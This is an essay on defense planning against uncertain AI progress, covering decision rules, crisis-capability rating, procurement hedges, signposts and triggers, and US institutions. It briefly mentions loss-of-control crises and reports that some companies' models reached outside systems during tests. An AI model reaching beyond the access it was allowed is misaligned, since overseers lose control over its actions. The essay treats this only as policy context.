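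The formulas traders use to value financial options rarely work well for defense planning, because they rely on market prices and the readiness of a reserve squadron isn't traded on any market. Danzig also warns against copying investors' methods too freely. An investor can hold a hundred companies and let some fail, but the Pentagon buys more or less one Army and one Navy and expects to keep them for decades.

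### Rating capabilities against crises

All four rules compare whole plans, but a government also has to choose among dozens of separate hedges, such as a team that can shut down a rogue AI or an agreement with allies to share warnings. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tried out a way to compare these hedges. Most of these researchers worked only for the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact.

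The team began with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, dangerous concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats, and AI-assisted cyber threats. They chose three axes for each kind. For cyber threats, the axes are whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many people could cause it, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The team looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations within each kind, preferring the more severe where several fitted. The full library has about 28 scenarios.

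In this method, a capability is an action a government can take on a target, such as cutting off a model already in use. The team asked three yes-or-no questions, called gates, about each capability in each scenario. Does the crisis create a need for it? Could a competent government put it together in time without having prepared? Would the response fail without it? They then scored its effectiveness and its harm to others from one to three.

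Decision rules differ in which of these answers they require. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in every scenario where it is needed, at least partly effective and not severely harmful. A stricter rule counts only capabilities that change the course of the crisis, and another counts only those that do no harm to outsiders. Two more rules count only capabilities with no substitute, one in all scenarios and the other in just the existential ones.

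Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. The exception was the strict effectiveness rule, under which mobilizing institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios and cutting off deployed models came first with 32%. Coordination seems to help a little in almost every crisis, while containment can be decisive in the few where it applies. If that holds, a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators already exist, both of which cost very little.

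They also found that 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated would need preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable at once. This is awkward for anyone who buys hedges one at a time. If a response needs 12 capabilities and the government has an independent 90% chance of having each one ready, the chance that it has them all is

0.9^12 = 28%

Eleven of the 12 might be worth little more than none, so a planner should price such hedges as a set.

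These results are only a demonstration. The team identified 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice, and supplied the ratings themselves. They say they do not hold the ranking strongly. Rating the other 52 capabilities could easily change the order. Rating all 65 across 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments per rater, each with up to five judgments.

The name "no-regret" is also too strong, because the rule leaves out price. A capability qualifies if it helps without backfiring, so one that cost $50 billion could qualify even though the country might regret buying it. The pilot wasn't meant to divide up a budget or determine when to act.

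For defense planners, the larger gap is in the scenarios. The team compared its library with the British government's five futures for 2030, and only 14% of it fitted Slow Burn, the slowest. A library of AI crises favors hedges against AI that is too strong. A defense ministry could add scenarios in which AI falls short of expectations, a supplier withdraws or an enemy corrupts the models, and then rate a capability such as "run a targeting cell by hand". That capability would be needed in all three, and the ministry would have to prepare it in advance because the skill takes years to rebuild.

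### Equipment for an unknown war

Danzig's *Driving in the Dark* (2011) proposes changes to how the military buys everything, whatever the threat. The first five of its ten propositions explain why people will always need forecasts and why long-range security forecasts will keep failing. Danzig considers scenarios good practice but doesn't think they prevent this failure. The other five propositions are hedges: deciding faster while delaying some choices, making factories able to switch products, preferring adaptable equipment, building more things for short use, and paying for competing designs.

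The case for buying quickly comes from Iraq, where roadside bombs caused 50 to 80% of American deaths from the summer of 2005 to the spring of 2008. All the main types of bomb had appeared by 2004 or 2005, but the Pentagon did not act on a request for better-protected vehicles until late 2007. Danzig wants a second purchasing process set up in advance, which the defense secretary can turn on for urgent needs nobody predicted. Hegseth's 30-day rule also aims for speed, but it applies to every new model, urgent or not.

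The advice to delay some choices suits AI especially well. A ship's designers can settle the hull design now and choose the software shortly before delivery. Danzig notes that the Pentagon's procedures discourage such delays, because budget officials treat an unresolved choice as a weakness in the plan.

To illustrate adaptability, Danzig contrasts the B-52 bomber with the F-22 fighter. The B-52 has a lot of room, and the Air Force has kept finding new things to put in it. The F-22's designers built it for a narrow mission. The comparison is a little unfair, since an enemy with good fighters is a fairly predictable problem and the B-52 would not solve it. Danzig accepts that specialized equipment is better where the future is predictable, but objects that the Pentagon scores weapons on agreed scenarios and gives flexibility no value.

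A planner can roughly estimate the value of flexibility. Suppose an aircraft costs $100 million with a cockpit, or $112 million if it can also fly without a pilot, and converting it later would cost $60 million. The flexible version is worth buying if the chance of needing the conversion is above 12/60, or 20%. Danzig describes a fuller method from Owen Brown and Paul Eremenko, who propose calculating a system's value with and without the flexibility across many scenarios.

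Competing designs are the most expensive of the five, because the Pentagon would have to start more programs than it could finish and then cancel some. Allies sometimes provide variety for free. The United States had neglected minesweeping, for example, and when it needed minesweepers near the Strait of Hormuz, Italy had them. But competing designs protect against an AI plateau only if they don't all depend on the same AI.

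These hedges handle both stalls and surprises better than anything RAND has proposed for AI, because their usefulness doesn't depend on what goes wrong. They are also the hardest to cost. Danzig gives no total, and an adaptable force pays a little extra on almost everything it buys.

### Riding out the race

RAND's proposals address a narrower danger, that the race for AGI itself leads to disaster. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Their strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it down. It is modeled on the Cold War, when each side became less tempted to attack first once it knew the other could survive the attack. Similarly, a country that could ride out a rival's AI breakthrough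 would have less reason to panic about one.

According to an anonymous blog post, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), the paper calls this a relatively low-cost strategy and proposes two new agencies, one to develop countermeasures and one to track rivals' AI. The blogger doubts that the strategy would be low-cost, since hardening and dispersing data centers would be expensive and could slow research. This objection seems right for existing centers but less so for new ones, because planners can choose separate sites and plan spare power lines before construction starts.

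The same blogger raises the harder objection that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, might improve itself. If a rival's AI improved faster than the United States could build countermeasures, riding out the transition would only delay defeat. But nearly every other hedge would also fail in that case, except reaching self-improving AI first. Because of the fielding lag, this scenario is less likely for weapons that must be manufactured than for attacks on computer networks.

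In an earlier and broader RAND paper, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) argue that Washington has plans for AI technology but no strategy for the whole transition, and they offer six archetypes for thinking about one. A summary written by ChatGPT, Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, lists them as keeping the technological lead, spreading AI through the American economy, becoming the hub of the world's AI networks, making AI safe at home, sharing its benefits among Americans, and sharing those benefits with the world.

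Each of the six archetypes rests on a different idea of what success requires, so a planner can treat them as bets. If AI progress stalled and rivals caught up, keeping the technological lead would lose much of its value, while spreading AI through the economy would become more valuable because the advantage would go to whoever used existing models best. A country that pursued both would have a partial hedge but would do each more slowly. Mazarr and Agachi expect AI's effect on world politics to take longer than some enthusiasts claim, and they end with steps meant to be useful under any of the strategies.

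By September 2026, RAND had moved further toward spending money to keep options open. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) summarizes RAND's new "Freedom of Action" strategy in his newsletter, *Import AI 473*. The strategy is in effect a collection of real options. It would now fund AI safety, technology for checking whether countries keep AI agreements, modernization of the security agencies, and emergency plans, so that a later president could choose among seven very different strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China and a worldwide halt.

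The strategy depends on five uncertainties: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can restrain themselves, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's program. None of these is directly about whether AI will stall, though the possibility that the danger is distant partly covers that case. Some of the spending would be useful even if AI stalled, since modernized agencies and emergency plans help in any cyberattack. But none of it would train pilots to replace autonomous aircraft that didn't work.

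### Does hedging lose the race?

People who believe in the AI race have a serious argument against hedging. Money, engineers and a secretary's attention are limited, so a service that prepares for everything may do nothing well. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* describes the conventional wisdom that the race could be decided as early as 2030. If so, arriving second could be far more damaging than we assumed in the table.

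Suppose staged adoption lost 30 in a surprise, instead of the 8 in the table, because a rival that got there first kept its advantage, and keeping older forces lost 50. The largest regret of staged adoption would then be 25, and going all in would have the lowest maximum regret, at 9. On expected cost, going all in would be the better choice unless a stall was more than about 66% likely. Going all in can therefore be the right choice, depending on how long the advantage of getting there first lasts.

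The evidence on that is weak. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that Washington is preparing for a sprint to AGI when the contest is a marathon to spread AI through the economy, in which a country that falls slightly behind early can still win. DeepSeek's quick imitation of OpenAI's reasoning model supports this view, but a decisive military ability might not be so quick to copy, and a rival would probably hide it. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) adds that the contest could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country races because it fears the other will, and both end up worse off.

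Commitment and hedging are also easier to combine than the argument suggests, as the Navy showed with Polaris.

Some hedges may help a country compete. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that AI accidents will be normal and that modest advantages in resilience could compound over time. As an invented example, suppose two countries start level, and accidents reduce one country's output from AI by 1% each year and the other's by 3%. After ten years the first would be about 23% ahead. Nobody has measured the real rates. The argument also covers only hedges that people use every day, such as backups and monitoring, and not a reserve squadron, which provides no benefit until the forecast fails.

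### When a hedge looks like a threat

A rival can't see the intention behind a hedge. American planners who disperse data centers and hide some of them may be trying to survive an attack, but Chinese planners could conclude that Washington expects to start a war and wants to survive the retaliation. Stored warheads raised similar suspicions among Russian critics of arms control.

Mueller, who also helped write the Rideout strategy, sorts the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into three groups in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A country can protect its projects so that attacks would fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival so that peace looks better than attacking. Leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as its capabilities, because a rival might strike out of fear of a disarming weapon that nobody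 could build.

Threats seem the most dangerous of these hedges. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that great powers deter one another by being ready to sabotage any project close to superintelligence. Mazarr replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that no country could hit hundreds of AI sites in a rival's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that nobody would know when the critical moment had come. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other and might start a war over a misreading.

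Mazarr would combine a formal promise not to attack the other side's AI with good intelligence, steady investment and a much more resilient society. This combination assumes that superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly. If it came in one leap, earlier promises might not hold.

The plan also calls for both transparency and hiding parts of the AI industry, and these aims are in tension. Planners can reduce the problem by choosing hedges that are hard to misread. Backup generators at hospitals, trained human navigators and stronger encryption don't threaten anybody, but swarms of long-range drones do, regardless of their stated purpose. When two hedges give similar protection, the one that frightens a rival less is usually the better purchase because it is less likely to provoke a war.

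### Futures left off the list

A decision rule can only compare the futures that planners list, and they tend to list the ones they know or can bear to discuss. Twelve of the 15 national planning scenarios that the US government used in the 2000s were about terrorism, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, so the list of capabilities it drew from them was also weighted toward terrorism. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The country had prepared for a pandemic, but not for one that people without symptoms could spread.

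A department whose secretary has promised an AI-first force and researchers who study superintelligence both have reasons to leave an AI stall out of the futures they consider. The department would find it uncomfortable, and the researchers would find it dull. Sullivan and Feldman kept a stall in half of their eight worlds because they used every combination of answers, as Mengesha and colleagues also tried to do. Even with this method, someone has to choose the axes along which the worlds differ. *The rise of the futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) found common biases to guard against, whether planners use probabilities or only possibilities.

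Suppose a planner adds a fourth column to the loss table for a case in which an enemy finds a flaw in the AI models the service relies on. The losses are 25 for going all in, 4 for older forces and 14 for staged adoption. Staged adoption still has the smallest maximum regret, but that regret rises from 3 to 10. Without the fourth column, the planner would think the service was well protected, and could miss the strong case for keeping some units that can fight without AI and for working out what they would cost.

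## Setting signposts, triggers and reviews

A military service that keeps some units able to fight without AI has to decide how long to pay for them and what evidence would make it disband them or add more. If officials wait for that evidence before debating the decision, the debate will use up their warning time. They can settle most of it early by setting a trigger, which is a signpost level at which a named official must take an action agreed in advance.

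American law has a trigger for weapons that cost too much, but no similar rule for programs whose AI forecasts have failed. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, if a major program's cost per unit rises at least 25% above its current baseline or 50% above its original one, the defense secretary must end the program or certify to Congress that it is essential and has no cheaper substitute. The Sentinel missile crossed that threshold in January 2024. The Pentagon certified it in July, as it does most programs that reach this point. Still, the law makes a named official defend the program by a fixed date, which nobody had to do for Future Combat Systems until Congress ordered a review.

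### Building a trigger

Suppose a headquarters plans to cut its targeting staff from 2,000 people to 20 because it expects AI to do 99% of the work. It should measure the share of realistic test cases that the AI handles correctly without help, since the cuts depend on that share. How often staff use the tool would be a poor measure. The headquarters should also test the newest models from the laboratories because, given the fielding lag, anyone who looked only at the tools already in use would miss a plateau.

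The trigger level comes from the plan. At a score of 98%, the remaining work would need 40 people, twice as many as planned, so the headquarters could stop the cuts whenever the score was below 98%. Whoever controls the number of staff should own the trigger, and somebody else should run the test, because an owner who wants the cuts has a reason not to run it.

The action also needs a rule for reversing it, or officials will hesitate to take it. If the cuts stopped when the score fell below 98% and resumed when it rose above that level, a score that fluctuated around 98% would stop and restart them several times a year. Requiring two scores above 99% before the cuts resume would prevent this.

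The table applies the same method to four forecasts. Its levels are invented, and in a real register they would come from the plan's own figures.

| Signpost | Level | Owner | Action | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall: best model's score on secret intelligence tasks | Gains under 2 points in a year, over three or more releases, and is still below 90% | Deputy defense secretary | Freeze cuts to analysts in the next budget | Lift the freeze after a 5-point gain that lasts for two tests |
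| Stall: drones one operator can control under jamming | Fewer than five in the 2028 trial, when the plan assumes ten | Army vice chief of staff | Halve the next drone order and train more operators | Restore the order after two trials with eight or more |
| Surprise: new models' success at breaking into copies of military networks | Half of attempts work on networks that no model could enter six months earlier | Head of Cyber Command | Let network commanders disconnect without asking first | Authority ends after 90 days unless renewed |
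| Surprise: months by which China's best model trails America's on military tasks | Under three, when the plan assumes twelve | Under secretary for research and engineering | Pay to design defenses against drones that need no pilot | Stop before production if the gap stays above six months for two quarters |

The first row includes the 90% condition because scores also flatten when a test has become too easy. The last row requires a number that the Pentagon may not have. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for the department's estimate of the gap between American and Chinese frontier AI, and what it would need to make the estimate more precise. His letter, in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), also suggests watching power use, cooling and chip shipments for signs of secret data centers.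 These signs are useful because a power plant is harder to hide than a model kept off the internet.

### When the alarm is wrong

Any signpost will sometimes fire in a year when nothing unusual is happening. Suppose a surprise has a 10% chance of occurring in any given year, and a signpost catches 80% of surprises but also fires in 15% of ordinary years. In 1,000 such years there would be 100 surprises, and the signpost would catch 80 of them. It would also fire in 135 of the 900 ordinary years. The chance that a firing means a surprise is therefore

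80 / (80 + 135) = 37%

Almost two in three of the signpost's alarms are false. It is still useful, because an alarm raises the estimated chance of a surprise from 10% to nearly 40%, and a year without an alarm lowers it to about 2.5%.

When a trigger firing has a 37% chance of signaling a real surprise, the first response should be cheap and reversible. If a $50 million response would prevent $1 billion of losses in a real surprise, it would prevent about $370 million in losses on average. But if scrapping a class of ships would save $4 billion in a real surprise and waste $3 billion in a false alarm, doing so after one firing would lose about $400 million on average.

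Officials could wait for a second signpost to fire before scrapping the ships. If it had the same record as the first and were independent of it, there would be a 76% chance of a surprise when both fired, enough to justify scrapping them. But both would fire in only 64% of surprises. They probably wouldn't be independent either, since one impressive model could set off both.

The 10% is a guess, and experts disagree about it. For somebody who puts the yearly chance at 2%, the same firing means a 10% chance of a surprise, and for somebody who starts at 30%, it means a 70% chance. On these figures, both should still approve the $50 million response, so officials can agree on a first step even if their forecasts differ.

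Another reason to keep the register short is that people would stop reading it after a few years of frequent false alarms. If each signpost fired in 15% of ordinary years, independently of the others, a register of four signposts would raise at least one false alarm in about half of those years, and a register of ten would do so in 80% of them.

### The committee for AI futures

The Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee has enough authority to run such a register, at least on paper. The defense act that ordered a common method for assessing AI models also created the committee, in Section 1535. Its co-chairs are the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In July 2026, they were Stephen Feinberg and General Christopher Mahoney. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the services, the chief AI officer and the under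 secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance.

Congress gave the committee much of the work described above. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), it must analyze where AI is heading over several time horizons, assess what adversaries might do with it, and study the effects on commanders, training and doctrine. It must also write a strategy for adopting advanced AI, with measurable goals to guide budgets, and develop defenses against enemy AI. The committee must meet at least every three months, and its report is due on January 31, 2027. The unclassified part of the report must be public.

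The final law improved on an earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), by adding the quarterly meetings and the link between goals and budgets. But it dropped the bill's definition of artificial general intelligence, so members could disagree about whether a model had met the condition they were preparing for. The committee's main task concerns AI "more advanced than any existing" systems. Its members could treat a stall as one possible path for AI, but the law doesn't require them to plan for one. Banks's letter was more balanced, since he wrote that nobody knew whether progress would be fast or slow.

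It is not clear whether the committee exists. The Pentagon had to set it up by April 1, 2026, but as of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee had formed or met. The law doesn't require an announcement, and the Pentagon does not appear to have made one since. Even if the committee started on time, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due, with no staff or budget of its own.

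The committee ends on December 31, 2027, so it could not act on most of the signposts in a plan that runs to 2032. But it could write the register and assign each trigger to a permanent office. An amendment proposed in June 2026, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have given the Pentagon's AI office a lasting duty to prepare for artificial general intelligence.

That office would first have to be clearer about who works there. After the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, its website no longer listed any officials except its chief, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that the Pentagon would not confirm who was running the Maven targeting system. Staff may know who is responsible, but a trigger should name a position and a deputy so that someone still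 owns it after a reorganization.

### A secret test and 30 days' notice

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is closer to a working trigger because it provides for a measurement, a threshold and an official to apply it. The order, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, tells agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

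Its action is weaker. The agencies must design a voluntary arrangement under which companies can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The government can also help choose those partners. Trump ruled out using this section to create a mandatory license, so a company can decline. Designating a model also doesn't require anyone to disconnect a network, move money or change a plan.

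The 30 days would still help. Testers would have at least 60 days with the model if the company gave the full period, the NSA shared its access, and the Pentagon then took the 30 days after public release that Hegseth allows. In a jump like the one in spring 2026, the government could have begun repairing its own systems before the selected companies received the model.

The agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to set all this up. On August 5, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers were criticizing its "ad-hoc" strategy. If the NSA keeps every model's score, the same test could also reveal a stall in cyber abilities with almost no extra work, though it would not measure progress in robots or intelligence analysis.

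### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump created a task force above the level of the Pentagon. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) explains that Clayton leads this Super Intelligence Force and reports to the president and his chief of staff. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The task force's access to the president could be its greatest advantage, since responding to a warning that affects several departments requires someone who can instruct them all.

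The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends around February 12, 2027, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The group asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of AI models. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of hacks, breaches and similar problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. These warnings could reveal a surprise in AI progress, but they would not reveal a stall, because a stall produces no incident to report.

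Unless the White House amends its budget request for fiscal 2028, the first regular budget that either the steering committee or the task force can shape is the one for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028. By law, the 2028 request is due on February 1, 2027, one day after the steering committee's report and about 11 days before the task force's deadline. Presidents often miss that date, but the Pentagon will have made most of its choices by then.

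### The offices that looked further ahead

Two small standing offices used to do this kind of thinking. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, compared American and rival strength 20 to 30 years ahead. CNAS (2025) puts it at about a dozen staff with a research budget of roughly $20 million. In it, Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked at the office, credits it with foreseeing China's military challenge decades early. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) reports that on March 13, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office's staff reassigned and its contracts canceled, and asked for a plan to rebuild it.

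Hegseth restored the office in reduced form that October. But the Office of the Secretary of War's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026) still listed Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions" in July 2026. Both can be true if the office survives at a lower rank, because the list covers senior positions. The director used to advise the defense secretary directly. If the director has lost that access, it may be harder to tell the secretary that his plan rests on a bad assumption.

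The Strategic Futures Group wrote *Global Trends*, a long-range forecast that the intelligence agencies published every four years. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, closed the group. Her office's fact sheet accused the group of neglecting its purpose and said its draft of the 2025 edition broke professional standards to push a political agenda. KION, a California broadcaster, noted that the fact sheet included no evidence for these claims. Former officials told The New York Times that the draft's warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's agenda, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*.

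ODNI named no successor to the group. It also told its research agency, IARPA, to work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that the whole office would shrink from nearly 2,000 people to about 1,300. *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that an acting director removed about 50 more in June 2026. The remaining public efforts are shorter: a yearly threat assessment, a committee that expires in 2027, a 120-day task force, and a smaller net assessment office. Classified work may fill some of the gap.

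Britain's National Capabilities Assessment, as its name suggests, covers what the government is able to do, whereas *Global Trends* covered what might happen. An assessment of capabilities can show how long a response would take, which planners also need to know for the timing rule in assumption-based planning, but it can't reveal that AI is stalling or that a rival has caught up. The United States would benefit from doing both and having the same people compare the results.

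### Why warnings don't move money

Suppose a signpost is reached in March 2027, just after the 2028 budget request is due. A planner who waited for the next regular request would have no new money until October 2028, 19 months later. The wait could be longer, because Congress often passes spending bills late, and the temporary funding used in the meantime usually can't start new programs. Officials would therefore do best to review the register each spring, before the services send their budget proposals to the secretary's office in the summer.

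The Pentagon can move some money sooner. But larger transfers need congressional committees to agree, and Congress caps the yearly total, recently at around 1% of the defense budget or less. The law also generally limits these transfers to unforeseen military needs. A need tied to a trigger may not qualify, because planners foresaw it when they wrote the trigger. Congress could avoid this problem by approving a small reserve in advance and writing the signpost and its level into the law. Hegseth's Joint Acceleration Reserve could hold such money if he also allowed it to pay for a hedge against a stall.

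Secrecy can keep a warning from the people who have to act on it, as happened at the CIA after the Soviet atomic test in 1949. A program manager without the right clearance might keep buying equipment that a classified AI test had shown to be vulnerable. Without circulating the scores, the NSA could tell cleared budget officials that a model had crossed the level, and they could tell program managers which purchases to pause.

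Much of the evidence will come from AI companies, which have reasons to present it favorably. A company might not want investors to know that its next model is disappointing, or might want to sell a dangerous one before officials object. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with Trump that calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new legal requirements. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models reached outside systems during tests, so voluntary reporting does produce some bad news. But the government can't count incidents that companies don't disclose, so at least one signpost for each assumption should come from the government's own tests.

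The hardest obstacle is that the people responsible for the triggers are often responsible for the plan too. Michael oversees the Pentagon's AI office, is building the system for company warnings, and has a seat on the steering committee by law. He is well placed to connect a warning to a decision. But if the warning were that AI progress had stalled, he would have to tell Hegseth that the AI-first force needed more people and fewer drones.

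Some officials will reasonably object that no formula should decide such a question, since a signpost that is wrong two times in three shouldn't bind anybody to a large step. Congress could instead borrow the method of the Nunn-McCurdy Act and give the owner 30 days to take the agreed action or explain in writing to the defense committees why not. Many owners would probably choose to explain, but the committees would at least know that the signpost had been triggered and could ask about it again when the next budget arrived.
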